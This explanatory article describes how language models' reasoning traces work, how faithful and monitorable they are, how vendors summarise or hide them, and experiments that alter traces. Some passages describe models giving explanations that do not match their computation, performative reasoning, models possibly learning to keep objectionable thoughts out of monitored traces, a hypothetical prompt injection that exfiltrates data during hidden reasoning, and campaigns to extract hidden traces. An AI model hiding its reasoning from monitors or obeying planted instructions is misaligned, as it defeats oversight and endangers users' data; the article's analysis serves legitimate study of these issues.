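# Reading a Model's Chain of Thought: What It Reveals, How People Interpret It, and How They Revise Their Prompts

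## What is a reasoning trace, and why do people read it?

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a user's question and its final answer. It can run from a few lines to many pages, and it usually reads like someone working through a problem. The model may restate the question, try an approach, check a number, or drop the approach and start over. Researchers call this kind of text a *chain of thought*. A trace is the chain of thought written for one particular answer.

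When an answer looks wrong, people read the trace because the answer alone does little to show why. The trace seems to show where the reasoning went wrong or how the model interpreted the question, and therefore what to change in the prompt (the text that the user gives the model). How much a trace can really show depends on what sort of text it is, which in turn depends on how a language model produces text.

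### One token at a time

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, the model takes in all the text so far, runs it through a fixed stack of calculations, and returns a next token. The software attaches that token to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again on the slightly longer version. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure in one line:

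*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Here *S*₀ is the user's prompt, *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds, *M* is the model, and ⊕ means "attach to the end".

Only the text carries information from one round to the next. The model computes many internal numbers in each round, and the software stores some of them to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text. So once the model writes a step down, that step becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

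Take an invented example. A user asks: "A bakery makes 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells all but 8 of them at £2 each. How much money does it take?" A model might write this trace:

> 5 trays of 12 rolls is 60 rolls. It sells all but 8, so 60 − 8 = 52 rolls. The question gives no price for the 8 left over, so assume they bring in nothing. 52 × 2 = 104.

It then gives the answer, £104. When the model generates the token after "60 − 8 =", 60 is already in its input because the model wrote it earlier. Without the trace, the model would have to get from the question to the total without writing down any intermediate results. This is easy for a sum this small, but may be impossible for a problem with forty dependent steps.

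Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which you stand in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in, and in each interval you may read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results. You would also do some of the work in your head and write only the outcome, and you might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

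The model therefore has no memory of having written its trace. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, Alona Fyshe points out that if a researcher stops a model, edits its trace and restarts it, the model cannot distinguish the edited reasoning from its own. It continues from whatever text is there.

### From a prompting trick to a training method

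Before the term "chain of thought" took hold, Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate computations, which they called "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving computer programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The term took hold with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, and the model continued in the same style on a new question. This improved results only in very large models, of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they had without them.

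A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, adding it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%, but brought no gain on commonsense questions. The worked examples of Wei and colleagues had raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues ran the model twice, first to obtain the reasoning and then to obtain the answer from a new prompt containing both the question and that reasoning, so the written steps literally became input.

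In both cases the prompt led the model to reason at length, whereas reasoning models do so because of their training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw trace and, like other developers at the time, did not disclose the details of the training. In *What is a reasoning model?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann calls the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 a milestone partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method.

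In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes training a first version of the model, R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and included more checking and more changes of direction. They also became hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single trace. For R1 itself, the developers therefore added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which they report made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

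### Two jobs for one text

A trace does one job for the model and another for the person reading it. For the model it is working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this follows from the design of nearly all leading models. Within one round, information passes through the model's layers in one direction only. A result that emerges at the last layer can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token. Any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. (On easy problems there is no such need, and a model may write out steps simply because training gave it the habit.)

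To the reader, the same text looks like an explanation. It contains words like "therefore" and "wait", and it moves from the question to the answer in an order that a person might follow. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" and an opportunity to find out where the reasoning went wrong, but added in brackets that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. Many later writers have repeated the description without the caveat. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way of making a model interpretable.

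Notes that serve a program well as working memory may still be a poor explanation of how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 written down to reach 42. But that list doesn't explain how the program got to 42, because it leaves out the rule that connects the numbers. Levy and colleagues then imagine a second program that adds ten to every number before writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. This program works just as well, but anyone who takes its notes at face value misreads every number.

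The second half of this argument, about missing rules, is stronger than the first. The add-ten program shows that a model could use words in a private sense, and Korbak and colleagues concede this. But they point out that models learn language from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a strong tendency to use words in the ordinary way, so by default people can understand what they write. There is little reason to suspect that "60 rolls" stands for something else. The point about missing rules holds even when every word means what it appears to mean. The model needs to write only what the next round requires, which doesn't include why it chose one approach over another or what in the prompt decided that choice.

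In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that the reasoning text that is best for training a model can be harder for people to understand than the alternatives. They trained four small models to answer questions, using four kinds of reasoning text: raw traces from R1, summaries of those traces, explanations another model wrote afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by an algorithm. Raw R1 traces gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, and the algorithm's derivations did poorly. The order more or less reversed when 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rated the material on a five-point scale. Raters scored their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for the raw traces and 4.56 for the algorithm's derivations, and they found the raw traces far more tiring.

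This evidence is indirect because it concerns how well traces teach other models rather than how they serve as working memory for the model that wrote them. The ratings also measure only how clear and complete the text seemed, so a trace rated as complete may still have gaps.

### Before the answer and after it

Users also often ask for a model's reasoning after reading its answer, with a question like "how did you work that out?" The reply may look just like a trace, but it cannot have helped to produce the answer, because each token depends only on earlier tokens. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all.

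*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a case in which a model's explanation of its answer didn't match how it computed it. The researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used several routes in parallel, including one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them separately. The company cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, though that was enough to show the mismatch here.

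A trace written before the answer, unlike one written after it, could have shaped the answer. But it may not have, and it may leave out other things that did. The same researchers found that Claude, when given a hint about the result of a hard calculation, sometimes wrote steps that worked backwards from the hint.

### Faithful, legible, monitorable

When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that the chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Faithfulness and legibility are separate assumptions, and researchers have since added a third property.

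*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. Nobody can judge it from the text alone, because it also depends on the model's computation. A faithful trace can still be incorrect. If the model had multiplied 5 by 12, got 50, and used that figure to reach a wrong total, a trace containing "5 × 12 = 50" would be faithful but mistaken. (Barez and colleagues include sound reasoning in their definition, which seems to combine two separate questions.) Since the computation is hard to observe, researchers often test behaviour instead. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and trace for one question and has to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered version. The more the trace improves the prediction, the more faithful it is considered to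 be.

Researchers disagree about how much a faithful trace may leave out. Barez and colleagues want it to disclose all the relevant causes, but accept that it need not match the computation piece by piece. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint in the prompt. Researchers therefore disagree about how faithful traces are partly because they define faithfulness differently.

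*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow the trace, whether or not it is faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility for a typical reader who has no tools and needs the trace to be in the language of the prompt. A trace in another language can therefore score zero for legibility but get full marks for containing all the reasoning that the answer required.

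*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, for instance from the trace. It always depends on the observer and the property. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sensibly adds that the observer must do better than a simple baseline on cases that weren't used to set up the test.

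Their study includes an example of a trace that had some of these properties but not others. A model was looking for security flaws in computer code, and its trace gave a specific mechanism by which null characters (markers for the end of a piece of text) would supposedly make one program reserve too little memory. Three other AI models, acting as a jury, received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and all three accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it. The functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same marker, so the program reserves enough memory.

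Across all 59 cases, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The researchers also found some evidence, though statistically borderline, that the reasoning in these traces was connected to the computation. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. A trace can therefore be readable, and may even reflect real steps, without enabling this particular observer to catch the mistake.

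### The loop from trace to prompt

A person who uses traces to improve prompts works in a loop. They write a prompt, the model generates a trace and an answer, and they interpret the trace, revise the prompt and run the model again. In the bakery example, a reader might notice the assumption that the 8 leftover rolls earn nothing, remember that the bakery sells them for £1 each the next morning, and add that to the question. The next answer should be £112. This is one of the easiest cases, because the assumption is explicit in the trace and the reader can check the new total by hand. In harder cases, the reader has to guess which part of the trace mattered. The model receives only the revised prompt, not the reader's guess, and generates a new trace from it. Because generation normally includes some random choice between likely tokens, the second answer may also differ from the first for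 reasons unrelated to the revision.

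## Which part of the reasoning does a user get to see?

The reader who corrected the bakery question could see the whole trace, including the assumption about the leftover rolls. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually can't see all of it; the companies decide how much to show, and they have changed their policies several times since 2024.

### Four displays

A product can show the *raw trace*, exactly as the model generated it, or a *trace summary*, a shorter text that replaces it. It can also show only *status lines*, brief notes about what the model is doing, or only the answer. For the bakery question, a summary might read "I worked out how many rolls the bakery sold and multiplied by the price", and a status line might read "Calculating the takings". Both would be accurate, but they would omit the model's assumption that the leftover rolls earn nothing, which the user needed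 to know.

A status line may summarize a note the model wrote for the user, separately from its reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes "progress updates" that recent Claude models can write during longer tasks. Before a tool call (a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as edit a file), the model may write a note on what it has just found and what it will do next. The user receives a summary of this note, normally a sentence or two. A developer who asks for reasoning summaries gets both kinds of text in the same format, with nothing to tell them apart.

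### Who shows what

The part of the reasoning that a user sees depends mainly on whether the company keeps the model on its own computers or publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run it (an *open-weight* model).

OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning traces of its hosted models. Developers who use these models through an API (an interface that lets other software send prompts to a model) get no reasoning text by default. They can request a summary, though OpenAI may require their organisation to complete verification first. Google also provides summaries on request and can send them in parts while the model is still working. Anthropic's recent models return an empty reasoning field unless the developer requests summaries or, in a trial feature, progress updates alone.

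*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a survey of the reasoning that chat products and APIs displayed as of March 2026. The survey lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw traces in both their chat products and their APIs. It also lists Anthropic's API as showing raw reasoning, which contradicts Anthropic's own documentation, so its other entries may also be wrong.

| Developer | Chat product | API |
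|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (hosted models) | Summary | Nothing by default, summary on request |
| Anthropic | Summary | Nothing by default on recent models, summary or status lines on request |
| Google | Summary | Nothing by default, summary on request |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

The chat entries date from March 2026, except Google's, which dates from 2025.

OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and anyone who runs one can read its raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to process that text and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer it for the time being. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's note from August 2026, explains that the two cases differ little technically. The model writes a marker and then its scratch work, all as ordinary text. The software sends everything after the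 marker to a separate stream, and whoever runs the software decides what happens to that stream.

The model may therefore have written reasoning even when the display is empty. In *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its developer guide, Google tells programmers to expect some reasoning blocks without a summary, for example when the content is an image. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that summaries they had requested often came back blank. The token count is a better sign of whether the model reasoned. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens the model generated, because they charge for them.

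### How the displays changed

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers using the API paid for every reasoning token but saw no summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. In *'Please halt this activity'*, PC Gamer reported that OpenAI emailed some users who had questioned o1 about its reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. One prompt engineer got a warning for telling the model *not* to mention its "reasoning trace".

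DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed users its full reasoning trace. Users liked this, and the essay describes it as putting pressure on Western developers to do the same. In February, OpenAI began to show more of its o3-mini model's reasoning, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). The earlier summaries were short and sometimes wrong, and OpenAI replaced them with fuller summaries rather than the full trace.

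In 2025 Google, by contrast, replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers protested on Google's forum in a thread called *Massive Regression*. One had used the raw trace to find and correct the model's misinterpretations, and wrote that he would now have to guess. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, meaning that the model performed as well as before. But another Google employee conceded in the same thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. Developers using the API did gain summaries, since it had previously returned no reasoning text. Kilpatrick said that Google could explore bringing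 raw reasoning back to AI Studio, but in September 2026 its API guide still listed only summaries.

Anthropic withdrew its models' reasoning text in stages. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. With the Claude 4 models that May, Anthropic switched to summaries and told developers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the newer Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text unless the developer asked for a summary. Anthropic has kept that default for later models.

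Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also began hiding its reasoning in early 2026. Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* describes a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 sessions and found that the tool shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away as the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% to 100% over about a week. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that hiding the text had no effect on the reasoning itself. He wrote that most people don't look at it and that skipping the summaries makes the tool faster. Users could turn the summaries back on.

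Anthropic later traced the decline in quality to three other problems. One was a change on 4 March that lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium, which Anthropic reversed on 7 April. Users who suspected that Claude was reasoning less were therefore partly right, although the display was not the cause. Because the reasoning text was hidden, they had to infer the change from the tool's behaviour.

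### How a trace becomes a summary

Suppose a developer sends Claude the bakery question and asks for a summary of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude first writes its full reasoning, and Anthropic charges the developer for every token of it. A different model then summarizes that reasoning at no extra charge. Claude never receives the summary and writes its answer from the full reasoning.

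The developer receives the answer and a block with two main fields. One holds the summary, but is empty if the developer keeps the default setting. The other, called the signature, holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the conversation continues, the developer's software sends the block back, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature to reconstruct the original reasoning for the model's next prompt. OpenAI and Google also return encrypted reasoning. A model has no memory beyond its input, so it can use earlier reasoning again only if the developer's software sends it back with the next request or the company stores it.

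So the developer can store the reasoning and send it back, but can't read or edit it. If the visible field was empty, the server ignores anything the developer types there. But with an open-weight model, a person can change a line in the middle of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's reasoning, but it doesn't specify what counts as a key idea or how often the summaries preserve them. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic calls them particularly helpful for work on prompts. That seems plausible, because a model often begins by restating the question, so a misreading may show up there. Mythos Preview's summaries are condensed from the first word.

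A user might try to get around the summary by asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer. On several recent models, Anthropic may refuse such a request under a separate label, "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells developers to read the summaries instead. Even when a model complies, the user may get an explanation written after the fact, with all the problems described in the previous section.

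### Why companies hide the raw trace

The companies are mainly concerned about copying through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. The reasoning is especially useful for this because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out. A training experiment by Bhambri and colleagues supports this, since raw traces mostly did better than summaries.

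Companies also have some evidence that rivals are trying to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported that OpenAI had logged 16,000 such attempts by more than 4,000 accounts in July 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded. Anthropic made similar accusations against Moonshot, which had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

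Companies link copying to misuse. A copied model might help with a cyberattack that the original would have refused, because whoever made the copy doesn't have to add the same safeguards. Anthropic, too, says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse, but gives no details.

When it released o1, OpenAI gave monitoring as a third reason for hiding the chain of thought, alongside user experience and competitive advantage. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that if everyone can read the trace, the company has an incentive to train the model to keep it presentable. The model might then learn to leave objectionable thoughts out of the text while still acting on them, and the trace would no longer be useful for monitoring. A company that hides the trace can leave it untrained. DeepSeek's experience gives this argument mild support, since it shows its traces to users and trained R1 to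 write more readably.

Convenience is another reason to show summaries. Kilpatrick said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, and raw traces can be hard to read. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. His explanation for OpenAI's original decision, which he called cynical, was that the company may have realised people would notice how incoherent the traces were. He expects users to find summaries easier to understand, but doubts that this makes them a good record of what the model did. A teacher may likewise show the class a clean solution after many false starts.

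### What users object to

The developer Simon Willison objected to OpenAI's decision in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt but not see key details of how the model had evaluated it. The Gemini developers complained about the same loss a year later. Sean Goedecke's objection is narrower. He accepts that OpenAI may keep its traces secret, but he thinks the company should admit that its newer API exists largely to work around that secrecy, instead of promoting it as simpler.

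Others worry about security. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a Hacker News discussion from June 2026, one commenter argued that an attacker could plant instructions in material the model reads. The model might then follow them during its hidden reasoning, and even send out private data through a tool call, while the summary showed nothing unusual. The commenter gave no example of such an attack, but was right that users who pay for hidden tokens can't check whether those tokens were worth the money or the model was just repeating itself.

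These objections are strongest for people who build products or rely on a model for important work, and that group is small enough for companies to treat differently. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of access, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical applications and enough data for safety researchers to test their methods. The copying argument is weaker against this proposal than against showing everything to everyone, because a company could vet the recipients and hold them to a contract. It still applies, though, because one leak from a vetted customer would give a rival useful training data.

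### What a reader of a summary cannot check

When a summary contains a mistake, the reader cannot tell whether the reasoning model made it or the model that wrote the summary misreported correct reasoning. A mistake in the reasoning might call for a change to the prompt, but a user who revises the prompt because of a summarizing error is trying to fix reasoning that was already correct.

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how hard it can be to judge whether even a harmless summary is accurate. A user asks for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, describes wanting to add a hint of Paris's charm to the answer, but the answer is a single plain sentence. The model may have considered a livelier reply and dropped the idea, or the summary may have been embellished; the raw trace would show which.

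Omissions from a summary are harder to spot than mistakes because the text still reads coherently without the missing part. A summary can drop an assumption, as in the bakery example, or an approach that the model tried and abandoned. It can also make a tentative argument sound confident.

How often this happens is largely unknown, because outsiders rarely have both texts. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes a small comparison of displayed summaries with hidden traces for problems from the AIME, the mathematics exam mentioned earlier. It uses 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude models, the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. That ratio alone is weak evidence of how much important content was lost, since a long trace may repeat itself.

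In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. A derivation that comes after the answer may be a check or a justification, and a summary that put the steps in the usual order would hide that the answer came first. Another summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer. It included none of the mathematics, so it didn't show how the model solved the problem. The researchers think such faults are consistent with a weaker model summarising the work of a stronger one. The sample is too small, and too limited to mathematics, to show how common they are.

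## How much does the written reasoning contribute to the answer?

In half of the hidden Claude Opus traces in that comparison, the answer came before the derivation. Reading those traces more closely would not show whether the derivation affected the answer. To find out, researchers run counterfactual tests, in which they alter a trace, hold everything else fixed and check whether the answer changes.

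### Four ways to interfere with a trace

In the bakery example, the model wrote that 5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls, subtracted the 8 unsold ones, and multiplied 52 by £2 to get £104.

In an *early-answering test*, the researcher cuts the trace off partway and makes the model answer at once. Suppose the cut comes right after "60 rolls". If the model still answers £104, it did not need to write the remaining steps. If it answers £120, the price of all 60 rolls, it probably needed them.

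In an *error-insertion test*, the researcher changes "60 rolls" to "70 rolls" and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the written number, it will reach (70 − 8) × 2 = £124, but if it works out 5 × 12 again, it will still reach £104.

A researcher can also paraphrase the trace. If the answer then changes, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss, as in the imagined program that adds ten to every number it writes down.

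The last test replaces the trace with *filler* of the same length, such as a row of dots. Levy and colleagues point out that every extra token, whatever it is, lets the model do slightly more computation. If dots helped as much as the real trace, the benefit would come from this extra computation and not from the written steps.

Lanham and colleagues ran all four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The answers depended heavily on the trace for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Filler did not bring the gains that real reasoning did, and paraphrasing did little harm, which suggests the models were using the content of the steps. On most tasks, larger models relied on their traces less than smaller ones did. These models predate o1, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

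One question proves little, so researchers repeat the early-answering test on many. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The researcher cuts every trace at several points and counts how many forced answers match the answer the model gave after its full trace. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Share of the trace kept | Matching answers, easy questions | Matching answers, hard questions |
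|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 28 |
| 25% | 94 | 40 |
| 50% | 97 | 61 |
| 75% | 99 | 85 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

On the easy questions, the model gives the same answer 90 times out of 100 before writing anything. On the hard ones, it does so 28 times, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, and most of the matches appear as the trace gets longer. The average shortfall from 100 over the four cuts measures how much the answer depends on the trace. It is (10 + 6 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 5 for the easy questions and (72 + 60 + 39 + 15) / 4 = 46.5 for the hard ones.

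The test does not measure whether the answers are correct, since it only compares the model's answers with each other. An early match also does not prove that the model did not use the rest of the trace, because it might have used it to check and confirm its first answer.

### Answers that settle before the trace ends

Real models show a pattern much like the one in the table. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose 198 graduate-level science questions usually take several steps.

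They tracked each answer in three ways as the trace grew. The first was early answering. The second was a *probe*, a small program that they trained to predict the model's final answer from the numbers inside the model. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, another AI model, read the trace so far and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. This roughly stands in for a person reading along. When the first two methods find the answer well before the third, the model is writing as if it were undecided although its answer is already predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning.

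On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could not find an answer in the text until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers then measured the difference between how quickly the probe and Gemini gained accuracy over the trace, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its reasoning on hard questions was less clearly necessary than R1's.

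Two of R1's traces show the contrast. One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 wrote anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions of the language differ, and the probe's prediction changed to the new answer at the same time as the text.

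The Python question also shows why saying "the model had already decided" can be too strong. A probe predicts the final answer, but it can't distinguish a decision from a strong initial leaning. The probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so even when it is 90% confident, about one final answer in ten should differ from its prediction.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the trace can continue long after the useful part. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens.

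There is some evidence that words such as "wait" mark the places where the reasoning mattered. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces contained about 0.020 reversals, reconsiderations or sudden realisations per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. A change of direction is a sign, though not a strong one, that the answer was uncertain, but it is a poor guide to when the answer changed. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, while in gpt-oss the written change seemed to come first, and the pattern varied with how many steps the researchers counted as "close".

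Which questions are easy depends on the model. In the R1 family, the probe could predict larger models' answers earlier in the trace. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Two models can therefore write similar traces for the same question even when only one of them needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

### When the model follows a wrong step

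Early answering shows whether a model could have answered without the rest of its trace. Researchers use error insertion to test whether the model relies on the steps already in the trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran this test mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They collected 21,238 continuations.

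In the GSM8K word problems, they changed a number or an operation. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Gemma's final answer was then wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Inserted errors carried through to the answer more often on the sets that were harder for Gemma, whose normal accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

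This comparison varies both the task and the kind of error, since the word problems had numerical errors and the other sets had false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. False statements misled Gemma in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while numerical errors misled it in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic questions in BIG-Bench Hard. In a statistical breakdown, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

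That split seems too simple. On the same multistep arithmetic questions, false statements misled Gemma about a fifth to a quarter of the time, far less often than wrong numbers did. Difficulty seems to be the main influence, but a wrong number in a calculation can clearly mislead the model more often than a false statement about the calculation.

A model that ignores one wrong step may still be using the rest of its reasoning, so the result doesn't establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning and the trace carries no signal. A model that is given "70 rolls" and continues with 60 still has the question and any correct steps before the error, and it may have used those to repair the mistake. In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) mention earlier experiments in which models corrected an inserted calculation error because the surrounding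 text revealed it.

A model may also follow an inserted error even when it doesn't need the trace for its calculations. Among the MMLU subjects, inserted errors misled Gemma least in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most in "global facts" (53.7%). Questions about facts depend more on knowledge than on long derivations, so Gemma was probably uncertain of the facts and followed the inserted text. Error insertion therefore measures both how much a model uses the trace to work out its answer and how easily written text sways it. This susceptibility to written text matters in ordinary use too, because a false statement can enter a trace from a search result or another program's output.

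Jia and Mu repeated the test with a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Inserted errors spread less on easy and hard tasks alike, and the difference between the two was smaller. They attribute this to the checking habits that reasoning models learn in training. Their figures for how often models openly correct an error are unreliable, because an AI judge sorted the continuations, and the share of recoveries it labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. The number of wrong answers did not depend on those labels.

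### Do the steps carry information?

Saha and colleagues tested individual steps without adding errors to them. They first built a diagram of which numbers and formulas in a trace feed into which others. For the bakery, 5 and 12 lead to 60, 60 and 8 lead to 52, and 52 and 2 lead to 104. They then hid chosen steps from the model when it computed later tokens. If hiding "60 rolls" makes the model less likely to produce 104, that step was carrying information from the question to the answer.

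They built 1,671 such diagrams for mathematics problems and tested 15 open-weight models. The steps in the diagrams contributed causally to the final answer. But OpenAI's o3 wrote all the traces, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that models use good written steps when given them, but not that each model depends on the steps it writes itself.

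Training experiments, however, seem to show that models can learn to answer accurately from incorrect reasoning. Saha and colleagues describe work by Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on reasoning traces after replacing up to half of the numbers at random. This barely reduced the model's performance. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues found that models trained on traces with no valid connection to the planning problem still gave accurate answers.

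The result with random numbers is compatible with the *KisMATH* findings. A model may learn from damaged examples how to break a problem into parts and check its work, and still write and use correct numbers on a new problem. This does not explain the result from Stechly and colleagues, in which the trace could be irrelevant to the problem and the answer was still correct. Their result shows that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that this is common in commercial products, whose models learn mainly from ordinary writing.

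### Steps that the model never writes

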